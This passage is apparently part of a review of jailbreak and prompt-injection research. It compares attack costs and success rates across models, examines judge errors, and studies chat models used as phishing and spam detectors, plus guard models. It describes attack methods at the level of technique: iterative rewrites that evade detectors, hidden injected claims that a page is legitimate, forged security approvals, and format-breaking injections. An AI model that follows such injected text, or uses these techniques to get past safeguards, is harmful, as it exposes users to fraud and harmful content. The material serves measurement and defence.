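Ehghaghi and colleagues tried three attacks with 200 harmful requests. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates, such as a role-play. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. The third attack is GCG, the suffix search. The table shows the results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with computation in TFLOPs (trillions of operations).

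| Parameters | GCG, compute to 50% risk | PAIR, compute to 50% risk | Templates, compute to 50% risk | GCG, success within ten steps | Templates, success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The cost of the suffix attack rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the cost of the template attack rose only 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are much better protected than smaller ones against high-cost attacks but almost as exposed to low-cost attacks.

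Much of this contrast comes from measuring attacks by the computation they use. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it takes about 15 times as much computation to run. GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so its computation would rise up to 15-fold even if it succeeded after the same number of steps. The template attack runs the target only once per step, and its judge uses the same amount of computation whatever the target's size, so its total rises less. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists suffixes more.

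The absolute figures are also doubtful. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the judge, which has 8 billion parameters, usually receives 1,800 to 2,200 tokens of input. By their own formula, a single verdict would take about 30 TFLOPs, more than the 8.2 they report for the whole template attack on the smallest model.

The ranking of the attacks is more useful, because an attacker can choose the one that needs the least computation. Against the largest model, templates reached 50% risk with about one eighteenth of the computation that GCG needed, and they succeeded more often. In practice, all the attacks were fast enough that the computing time would hardly deter anyone. On one graphics processor, templates and PAIR each took up to an hour to work through all 200 requests, or at most 18 seconds per request. GCG took three to ten hours, or about one to three minutes per request.

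### Training that lowers the cost

Developers usually release a model after its last stage of training, but that version isn't always the hardest to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first has only had pretraining. The second has also learned to imitate example answers, and the third has learned from preferences between answers. The fourth has also been trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

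| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG, compute to 50% risk | PAIR, compute to 50% risk | Templates, compute to 50% risk | Templates, success within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| After imitation | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| After preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| After checkable rewards | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

All the tuned versions were harder to break than the pretrained one. But breaking the final version with templates took half as much computation as breaking the version tuned only to imitate examples. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the preference data contained too few attacks and that the checkable rewards did little to reinforce refusals, but they did not test either explanation.

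Meade and colleagues found the opposite with suffixes, which worked better on models trained only to imitate than on models trained on preferences. The content of the training data may therefore matter more than the type of training.

Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs for PAIR and from 21.2 to 24.5 for templates. But GCG, which never reached 50% risk on the ordinary version, reached it on the safety-trained one with 189.0 TFLOPs, and its success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything in that data. This would explain why the training didn't help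 against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

The protection also varied by topic. With templates, reaching 50% risk on the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests.

"Not reached" in the table means only that the attack did not reach 50% risk within ten steps. GCG changes one token per step, so ten steps are a very short search. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt any of the attacks to the models' defences, and an attacker who did might need less computation.

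An attacker can save money by building suffixes on a small surrogate model. In one experiment, suffixes built this way worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off, so a longer search on the surrogate would probably have added little.

It is unclear which surrogate produced this result. The surrogate is Tulu 3 after preference training in the description of the experiment, but the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the results. If it was Qwen2.5, the search took very little compute, but the surrogate came from the same developer as the target, which may have helped the suffixes transfer. If it was Tulu 3, the search took far more compute, but the suffixes also transferred between model families.

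### Hours of expert work

Computation is a poor measure of the effort behind attacks that people invent. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse. The first took ten minutes to break, and the jailbreak worked on 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the jailbreak worked on 89%.

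Two systems can't establish a trend, and the two times measure different kinds of work, although the UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the difference as a change between model generations. For the first system, the expert used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes leave out the time its discoverers spent. For the second, the expert had to invent an attack. If someone published that attack, the next person might need only ten minutes to use it, as long as the developer hadn't fixed the weakness.

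The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is also a one-off cost. If finding it takes a time $F$ and each use takes a further $c$, the cost per request over $n$ requests is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

If a jailbreak takes seven hours to find and is then used for 1,000 requests, the search adds about 25 seconds per request. Seven hours would be a lot of time to spend on a single question, but little for a criminal group that expects to use the jailbreak every day.

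Some evidence counts against a general improvement. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the jailbroken answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The strongest protection covers only some subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for recent models also differed between two developers, at about 30 minutes for one and five hours for the other. The institute's experts needed only about 20 minutes to jailbreak a model with public weights.

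A model's capability appears to be only weakly linked to its resistance to attack. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models did slightly better on average, but differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2$ = 0.097). Davies credits most of the progress to companies' spending on defences, including classifiers that detect harmful exchanges, rather than to greater capability. However, the competition mainly concerned AI agents and did not measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, so the result supports this explanation of the 40-fold increase only indirectly.

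Davies calls time a pretty rough metric. It depends on the attacker's skill, and the institute's experts have developed better methods, so a model that takes them seven hours to break now may be more robust than one that took seven hours two years earlier. The institute also expects that a novice would need far longer to develop such an attack. The results are therefore more reassuring for a developer worried about amateurs than for one worried about professional attackers.

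### Differences between model generations

Xu and colleagues compared more models. They ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using requests from HarmBench, a public collection. The table shows each model's average attack success rate and the success rate of the attack that worked best on it.

| Model | Year | Weights | Average of 13 attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
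| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | Closed | 59.2% | 95.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Open | 61.9% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Open | 41.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | Open | 56.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Open | 61.6% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | Closed | 16.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | Closed | 35.1% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | Closed | 23.6% | 64.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Closed | 23.2% | 79.5% |
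| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | Open | 61.8% | 95.0% |

Xu and colleagues describe a large gap between earlier and more recent models. They suggest three reasons: training that makes models reason about safety rules before answering, extensive red-teaming, and several layers of defence. They also considered whether the newer models had seen HarmBench in training, since it has been public since early 2024, but concluded from two further experiments that this could not fully explain the gap.

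But a model's age explains the results poorly. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B are among the newer models, yet on average they were as easy to attack as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B from 2023. The four models that were hardest to attack on average are all closed, so their developers can add defences around them. Like the AI Security Institute's results, this suggests that a model's robustness depends more on its developer's defences than on its release date.

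The averages also make the gap look larger than it is for an attacker who can try several methods. The average success rate against o1-mini was 17%, less than a third of the rate against GPT-3.5. But the most successful attack on o1-mini worked 68.5% of the time, compared with 95% on GPT-3.5. The most successful attack on Claude 3.7 was ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task. It worked 79.5% of the time, while LLM-Adaptive, one of the strongest attacks on older models, worked 5% of the time. An average over 13 attacks falls whenever developers fix a well-known weakness, even if another attack works as well as before.

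### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

A study of more recent models also found that newer releases were not always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety.

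Franco tested all three models with two kinds of attack. In the tree search, an attacker model tries several versions of a prompt, drops the weaker ones and develops the rest, using the target's replies as a guide. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without feedback. Franco also tried fixed obfuscation methods, such as ciphers and standard role-plays, on the two older models. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

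| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fable 5 was the most robust model, and Fable 5.1, the newest, was the least robust. The combined row has 15,652 attempts per model, so chance can't explain the differences. These rates are per attempt, and both attacks were tried on each request, so at least one attack worked against Fable 5.1 on between 8.75% and 16.4% of requests. The lower figure applies if the persuasion attack succeeded only on requests where the tree search also did, and the higher figure applies if the two never succeeded on the same request.

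Fixed obfuscation almost never worked, despite about 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models. The attacks that worked took little effort and involved no human expert. About half of the tree search's successes against the Fable models came at its first step, and the persuasion attack has only one step.

The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it appears in the table, because the attacker model changed. Franco attacked the first two models with a version of Qwen3-32B that no longer refused requests, and attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a similar version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the decline may reflect a better attacker. Franco has not retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, and considers the direction of the change defensible but not its size.

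Franco argues that a better attacker should have improved both attacks about equally, but that persuasion became about 18 times as successful while the tree search did not improve once empty replies were excluded. The study's own table shows that the tree search did improve slightly with those replies excluded, from 9.74% to 12.07%. The argument also assumes that both attacks depend equally on the attacker's skill. A better writer might help persuasion far more, because it allows only one attempt, while the tree search can use failed attempts to improve later ones.

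A second, stronger argument is that the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would not make a model look safer. This suggests that Anthropic did improve safety in that area, but it doesn't show how much of the decline elsewhere was real.

Fable 5's low rates partly reflect how often it gave no reply. It returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only the attempts that returned text, the tree search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Persuasion still succeeded less often on the prompts Fable 5 answered (0.7%) than on those answered by Opus 4.8 (3.1%) or Fable 5.1 (9.5%). These comparisons may not be fair, because each model answered a different set of prompts and Fable 5 may have left the most dangerous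 ones unanswered.

Defences outside the model may also have affected Fable 5's results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8. Some replies in Franco's test may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

The models also had different weaknesses. On cybersecurity requests, the two attacks together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, but only 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 was the weakest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company choosing between these models would learn more from the results for its own field than from the overall ranking.

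### Errors by the judge

A judge's mistakes can distort any of the success rates above. Suppose a share $\pi$ of attacks really succeeds. If the judge recognises a share $s$ of the successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures, the measured success rate is

$$s\pi+f(1-\pi).$$

A judge might recognise 95% of successful attacks and wrongly count 5% of failed ones as successes. If half of all attacks succeed, the two kinds of error cancel out and the measured success rate is exactly 50%. If only 1% succeed, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about five in six of the apparent successes are false. The same judge is therefore far less reliable on a robust model than on a weak one.

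Franco dealt with this problem by checking apparent successes twice. One model flagged replies during the attack, and five models from different companies then judged the flagged replies. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful. For PAIR, which Franco also ran on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed just 15.5% of the flagged replies. Without the panel, PAIR's success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

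The judges on the panel often disagreed. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges each labelled between 58% and 67% harmful. The combined success rates therefore depend heavily on how many judges have to agree that a reply is harmful.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
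| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four (the study's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one or two judges are enough to count an attack as successful. The panel also can't catch successes that the first model missed. For the tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used a different first model, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of its flags. Such a high percentage may mean that this model flagged only the clearest cases, so the true success rate against Fable 5.1 could be higher.

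Judges can make mistakes in both directions. Xu and colleagues found that they often rely on superficial phrases such as "sure", and misjudge harmful content in fiction. In a small sample of confirmed successes, Franco found that about a fifth of the replies began by refusing or by sounding educational, then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would have made the opposite mistake and counted these as refusals.

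Xu and colleagues also compared several judges with human reviewers. A group of cooperating models came within 0.34 percentage points of the attack success rate that the humans found, while a single model giving yes-or-no answers was off by 11.66 points. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but used about one eighteenth as many tokens as the group. These figures compare only overall rates, so a judge that counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed ten successful ones would appear to agree with the humans perfectly.

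A poor judge can even make two similarly robust models look very different. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. It gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1, which would suggest that the newer model was much less robust. But the program recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted a refusal such as "I can't help" as a successful attack if the apostrophe was curly. It miscounted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's 250 replies this way, enough to explain about 20 of the 24 percentage points between the models. When a language model judged the replies instead, the rates were 17.2% for Llama 3 and 18.4% for Llama 3.1.

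That second judge has weaknesses too. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked it against human labels, and it counted partly harmful replies as successful attacks. Across all seven models, it classed 29.1% of replies as at least partly harmful but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman also conclude that a model's size does not predict its robustness, but seven models are too few to establish whether it does. The larger models tended to do better, though that trend could easily be due to chance.

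### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of AI models, expresses the work factor in money. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions, so the result is further evidence that leading models of the same period can differ greatly in robustness.

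Fable 5's success in this test is consistent with Franco's results. Franco's attacks on Fable 5 had a 21.7% success rate on misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test, but almost never worked on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Franco's results do not contradict this, because Fable 5.1's worst results were on subjects such as manipulation and white-collar crime, which Anthropic's strictest safeguards do not target.

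Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but none of the tests above included Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Results for earlier versions are a poor guide to these models, since Fable 5.1 came out less than three months after Fable 5 and seems to have been easier to persuade.

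## Chat models as detectors of phishing, spam and other malicious content

When a chat model decides whether an email is phishing, nearly all its evidence comes from the sender, who chooses the wording, layout, links and any hidden text. This gives an attacker two ways to beat the detector. One is to disguise the email. For example, a fraudster might replace a threat to close the victim's account within the hour with a polite reminder about an upgrade. The other is prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction to label the email safe.

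A disguised email must still persuade the victim, but injected text doesn't have to. It can influence the model while hidden from the victim, for example as white text on a white background or a comment in a web page's code.

### False alarms at realistic volumes

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested three chat models with a framework they call LLM-PEA. On a set of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 harmless emails, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled 95% correctly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 94% correctly and xAI's Grok-3 labelled 88% correctly.

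In real mail, phishing makes up far less than half of the total. One of the team's smaller tests had 9 phishing emails and 170 harmless ones, all in English. Claude caught 8 of the 9 (88.9%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 170 (2.4%), so 8 of its 12 alarms were real. That proportion depends heavily on how common phishing is. If a share $\pi$ of all emails is malicious, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

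$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose a company receives a million emails, of which 1,000 are malicious. At Claude's detection and false-positive rates, the detector would catch 889 of them but also flag about 24,000 harmless emails, so fewer than 4% of the emails it flags would be malicious.

The other two models would do worse, because GPT-4o flagged 10% of the harmless English emails and Grok-3 flagged 24%. Across roughly a million harmless emails, those rates would produce about 100,000 and 240,000 false alarms. A detector that catches 889 malicious emails could flag only about 9 in every 10,000 harmless ones if half of its alarms are to be real.

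A test with 170 harmless emails is too small to measure a rate that low. Four false alarms in 170 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.6% and 6%, so the share of real alarms in the example could be anything from 1.5% to 12%. To show with 95% confidence that it met the 9-in-10,000 standard, a detector would have to check at least about 3,400 harmless emails without flagging any.

When Hasan and colleagues had the same emails translated into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%, GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%, and Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3%. None of the models caught fewer phishing emails after translation, so changing the language did not directly help the attacker. However, the additional false alarms would make real ones harder to notice. The rates could be lower for emails originally written in Bangla, which may look more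 natural than those translated from English.

Newer models don't necessarily catch more phishing. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several current models 100 phishing and 100 harmless emails. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 64% of the phishing and GPT-5.6 Sol caught 61%, while three versions of GLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models, caught between 77% and 81%. The emails apparently came from the same public collection that Hasan and colleagues used. GPT-4o reached 95% accuracy in their balanced test, so it must have caught at least 90% of the phishing.

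The newer models may simply have had a higher threshold for flagging an email. Hasan and colleagues' prompt listed warning signs such as urgent language and suspicious links, whereas Li and colleagues asked the models to choose between "phishing" and "legitimate". GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 100 harmless emails, but that result is compatible with an underlying false alarm rate of up to 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms in the example above.

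### Rewording the message

To test disguised phishing, Hasan and colleagues took emails that all three models had caught and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one in professional business language without changing its meaning or requests. Of the 189 usable results, 24 (12.7%) got past Claude, 8 (4.2%) got past GPT-4o and none got past Grok-3. The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but the highest rate in its results is 12.7%. Grok-3's perfect score is also less impressive because it flags a quarter of harmless emails, and a model that flags that many will catch most disguised phishing emails too.

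This attack rewrote each email once, without checking whether the new version worked. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built one that learns from its failures, using a separate language model call for each step:

1. The first call explains why the detector flagged the message.
2. The second turns this explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. The third rewrites the message.
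4. The fourth checks that the new version still means roughly the same as the original.

If the detector still flags the message, or the meaning has changed too much, the process repeats with that feedback, up to eight times. The attacker sees only the detector's verdict, not its probabilities or weights.

On two collections of spam, this attack succeeded for 52% and 47% of the messages that GPT-4o had originally caught, and for 64% and 61% of those caught by the open model Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. An older method, which adds typos, swaps synonyms and paraphrases without such guidance, succeeded at most 1% of the time on either model. The guided attack cost about seven cents per message with GPT-4o, which is expensive for a single email but trivial if a spammer sends the same text to a million people.

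Sultana and colleagues gave the rewritten messages that had fooled GPT-4o to a spam classifier that had played no part in the attack. It mislabelled 86% of those from one collection and 99% of those from the other, though it was right about 90% of the time on unaltered spam. This classifier was not a chat model, so the result doesn't show that a message written to fool one chat model will fool another. In another test, GPT-4o wrote messages that got past Llama 3 about half the time, but GPT-4o received Llama 3's verdict after each attempt, so that test doesn't show this either.

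These success rates probably overstate the danger, because some of the rewritten messages would no longer work as spam. Sultana and colleagues found that the rewrites often replaced links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. When Llama 3 checked the meaning, it also approved versions that kept only fragments of the original. They point out that a spammer could put the links back. But the links may have been part of why the detector flagged the original messages, and the paper reports no test with them restored.

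Filters designed to detect tampering caught few of these rewrites. Perplexity filters, which can catch gibberish, missed at least 97% of the guided rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o on spam, because the text reads naturally. A language model prompted to detect manipulation missed all of them. Paraphrasing each message before classifying it worked somewhat better, restoring the correct classification for 22% of the messages in one collection and 25% in the other.

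### Commands and false claims aimed at the model

Plain commands have worked less often than rewording against some chat models. Sultana and colleagues found that a standard prompt injection on the same spam almost never worked on GPT-4o (0% and 0.7% of the two collections), but it worked on Llama 3 for 38% of one collection and 67% of the other. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's training, which taught GPT-4o to prioritise the operator's instructions over text from users.

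In LLM-PEA, Hasan and colleagues added a line to 1,000 phishing emails instructing the model to label every email safe. Grok-3 then labelled 12.3% of them safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude 1.3%. The paper counts all of these as successful attacks, but the models may have missed some of the emails even without the added line. Grok-3, for example, misclassified 12% of the paper's balanced set of emails with no injection.

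Hasan and colleagues added six different injections, one at a time, to the 189 emails that GPT-4o had reworded. The share of these emails getting past Claude fell from 12.7% without an injection to 2.9% with one. The share getting past GPT-4o fell from 4.2% to 1.1%, while the share getting past Grok-3 rose from zero to 1.6%. The two falls probably occurred because text declaring an email safe looks suspicious.

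False claims are harder to handle than commands. A model can learn to ignore an order to label an email safe, but it still has to assess a claim that the email is part of a staff training exercise, because such a claim is evidence and is sometimes true.

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested chat models on fake login pages with injected messages. They made pages that imitated ten well-known brands and placed 25 messages in eight locations on each, which gave 2,000 pages. Some messages were in code that visitors never see, and others were in tiny or nearly invisible text. The models received each page's code, address and screenshot. Without the injected messages, every model identified every page as phishing.

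The most effective injections claimed that the page was legitimate, for instance because it belonged to a university's security training. With a brief prompt, they succeeded 58% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 and 97% against xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Text hidden in the code generally worked better than text in the visible page. When Koide and colleagues put an injection in the web address and changed nothing else, the attack still succeeded against GPT-5 in 20% of cases.

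An attacker can also stop the detector from giving a usable verdict. Some injected messages contained violent or illegal requests, which could trigger the model's safety training and make it refuse to continue checking for phishing. Others asked for a different output format, such as answering as a police dog and barking the verdict, so the program expecting "true" or "false" could not read the answer. Others tried to exhaust the system with endless tasks. In several cases the model's explanation still mentioned signs of phishing, but its formal answer was unusable.

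Koide and colleagues count every result except a clear verdict of phishing as a success for the attacker. That is fair if the system lets a page through when it gets no verdict, because a refusal by the model then helps the attacker as much as a verdict that the page is safe. It is less fair if the system blocks the page or sends it to a person, since the attacker has then only added to the workload.

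Forged evidence also works on the latest models. Li and colleagues added text to phishing emails that looked like approvals from earlier security checks. When an email contained two such forgeries, GPT-6 Astra missed 33% of the emails it had previously caught, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed 28%. The GLM models missed only 8% to 11%. GPT-6 Astra had caught just 64 of the 100 phishing emails without the forgeries, so it caught about 43 under this attack. Some of that change is noise, since the model changed its verdict on 4% of emails when given the same text again.

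Criminals may not yet be using these methods widely. Koide and colleagues looked for injections aimed at AI detectors on real phishing sites and found no clear examples. Their search covered websites, not emails, malware or software packages, and hidden text is easy to miss. The result is also weak evidence about future attacks, because attackers have no reason to try to fool AI detectors until enough of their targets use them.

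### A defence against injected web content

Koide and colleagues also built a defence called InjectDefuser, which has three parts. The first puts the page's content between labels that an attacker can't predict and tells the model to treat everything inside them as untrusted. The second looks up the brand's real web addresses in a trusted list so that the model can compare them with the page's address. The third checks that the model's answer has the right format and treats serious errors as possible tampering.

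The table compares a brief prompt, a detailed prompt from earlier work and InjectDefuser. The first three columns of figures show how often the attacks succeeded on the 2,000 pages. The last two show how often the detector flagged 250 ordinary, little-known websites.

| Model | Attack success, brief prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, InjectDefuser | False alarms, brief prompt | False alarms, InjectDefuser |
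|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence helped every model, but only GPT-5 became hard to fool. Part of Gemma's improvement came from flagging more websites in general, including a quarter of the ordinary ones. The detailed prompt made Grok 4 Fast easier to attack, so longer instructions don't necessarily protect a model.

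GPT-5 did less well on real phishing pages than on artificial ones. Koide and colleagues added injections in nine ways to 25 real pages that the models had correctly identified as phishing. With InjectDefuser, 8.9% of the attacks on GPT-5 succeeded, compared with 52.0% with the brief prompt. The real pages may have been harder to judge, but the test also used a narrower set of injections, including the false claims of legitimacy that had worked best before.

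None of these attacks was tailored to the defence. An attacker who knew how InjectDefuser worked could look for claims that its instructions don't mention, or test versions of a page until one got through. Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors of injected text in this way in 2025, so the 0.3% is best read as GPT-5's failure rate against attackers who don't adapt.

### Conventional filters under attack

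Chat models would still be worth using if they failed less often than conventional filters. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on emails that GPT-4o had reworded to avoid detection. The table shows each detector's accuracy on 400 phishing and 400 legitimate emails, before and after the rewording.

| Detector | Type | Original emails | Reworded emails |
|---|---|---|---|
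| GPT-4o | Chat model | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3 | Chat model | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chat model | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Chat model | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Chat model | 95.4% | 89.5% |
| Gmail | Commercial filter | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Proofpoint | Commercial filter | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| SpamAssassin | Open-source filter | 96.8% | 89.8% |
| Logistic regression | Trained classifier | 96.8% | 88.5% |
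| Support vector machine | Trained classifier | 96.1% | 87.1% |

Only the phishing emails changed, so a detector whose overall accuracy fell by 4 points missed about 8 more of every 100 phishing emails. The best three chat models did better than the simple classifiers on the reworded emails, but their lead over Proofpoint is within the margin of error of about 2 points. Gemini did worse than any of the conventional detectors. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and the emails came from public collections that the chat models may have seen in training.

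The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of replacing a commercial filter with a chat model. A mail provider can use information that the sender doesn't write, such as the sending server's history or the number of other people who received the same message, but a chat model that reads only the text can't.

Conventional classifiers that do well in ordinary tests can still fail badly on altered text. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained two classifiers on about 66,000 and 50,000 emails. One weighs how often words and phrases occur, and the other is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Both were about 99% accurate on ordinary emails but only 64% accurate on 275 emails that software had manipulated. Labelling all 275 as phishing would have been 59% accurate.

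Most of the errors were false alarms. The word-based classifier still caught 87% of the phishing emails but also flagged 70% of the legitimate ones, while DistilBERT caught 91% and flagged 76%. The manipulation may not be the only cause, because the 275 emails came from a different source from the training emails, and Ahmed and Pourmoafi did not test the classifiers on the unmanipulated versions.

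Misspellings are a particular weakness of trained classifiers. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, attacked five of them with software that changed individual characters until the classifier failed. One attack succeeded on 97% of the phishing emails that a logistic regression classifier had caught, and on 95% of those that a small neural network had caught. When the team corrected the spelling in the emails that had got through, the two classifiers caught 94% and 89% of them. However, the team had not designed the attack to get past spelling correction, so a sender who knew about the correction could choose changes that it doesn't repair.

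Chat models probably cope better with misspellings, as ChatGPT did on AdvGLUE, but nobody has shown how much better. Kulal and colleagues' software tried many changes against each classifier and kept those that worked, whereas the typos and synonyms that almost never fooled GPT-4o in Sultana and colleagues' test were not selected by trying them on GPT-4o.

One advantage simple word-based classifiers still have over chat models is that they can't follow injected commands. But other purpose-built systems can be vulnerable to injected text. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, they added a sentence saying that the email was only a training example. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from a language model, then missed 62% of the phishing it had caught before, while the GPT and GLM chat models missed between 0% and 28%.

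Disguised messages can also fool the spam filters that people already use on their phones. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam from a new SIM card to phones running three messaging apps. They also tested online spam services and downloadable models. Every system missed more than 5% of the ordinary spam, and all were vulnerable to altered messages. The team used only alterations that survived delivery over a real network.

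Salman and colleagues trained their own classifiers on altered messages, which helped against similar alterations but much less against a different kind, such as letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet. They had more success combining differently built classifiers and flagging a message even if only a minority of them called it spam. This causes more false alarms, which could hide a bank's security code or a genuine payment warning, so they recommend different settings for banking messages and for traffic that is mostly advertising.

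## Models as guards on other models

Anthropic and OpenAI now put guard models around their leading models instead of relying only on the models' own refusals. A user who attacks a guard can see immediately whether a message got through, unlike the sender of a phishing email.

### Inputs, outputs and whole exchanges

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, give a simple rule for a system with one guard on the input and another on the output. Let $q$ be the user's message, $m(q)$ the main model's reply, $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ the two guards' scores for harmfulness, and $t_{\text{in}}$ and $t_{\text{out}}$ the thresholds. The user receives the reply only if

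$$f_{\text{in}}(q)<t_{\text{in}}\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{out}}(m(q))<t_{\text{out}}.$$

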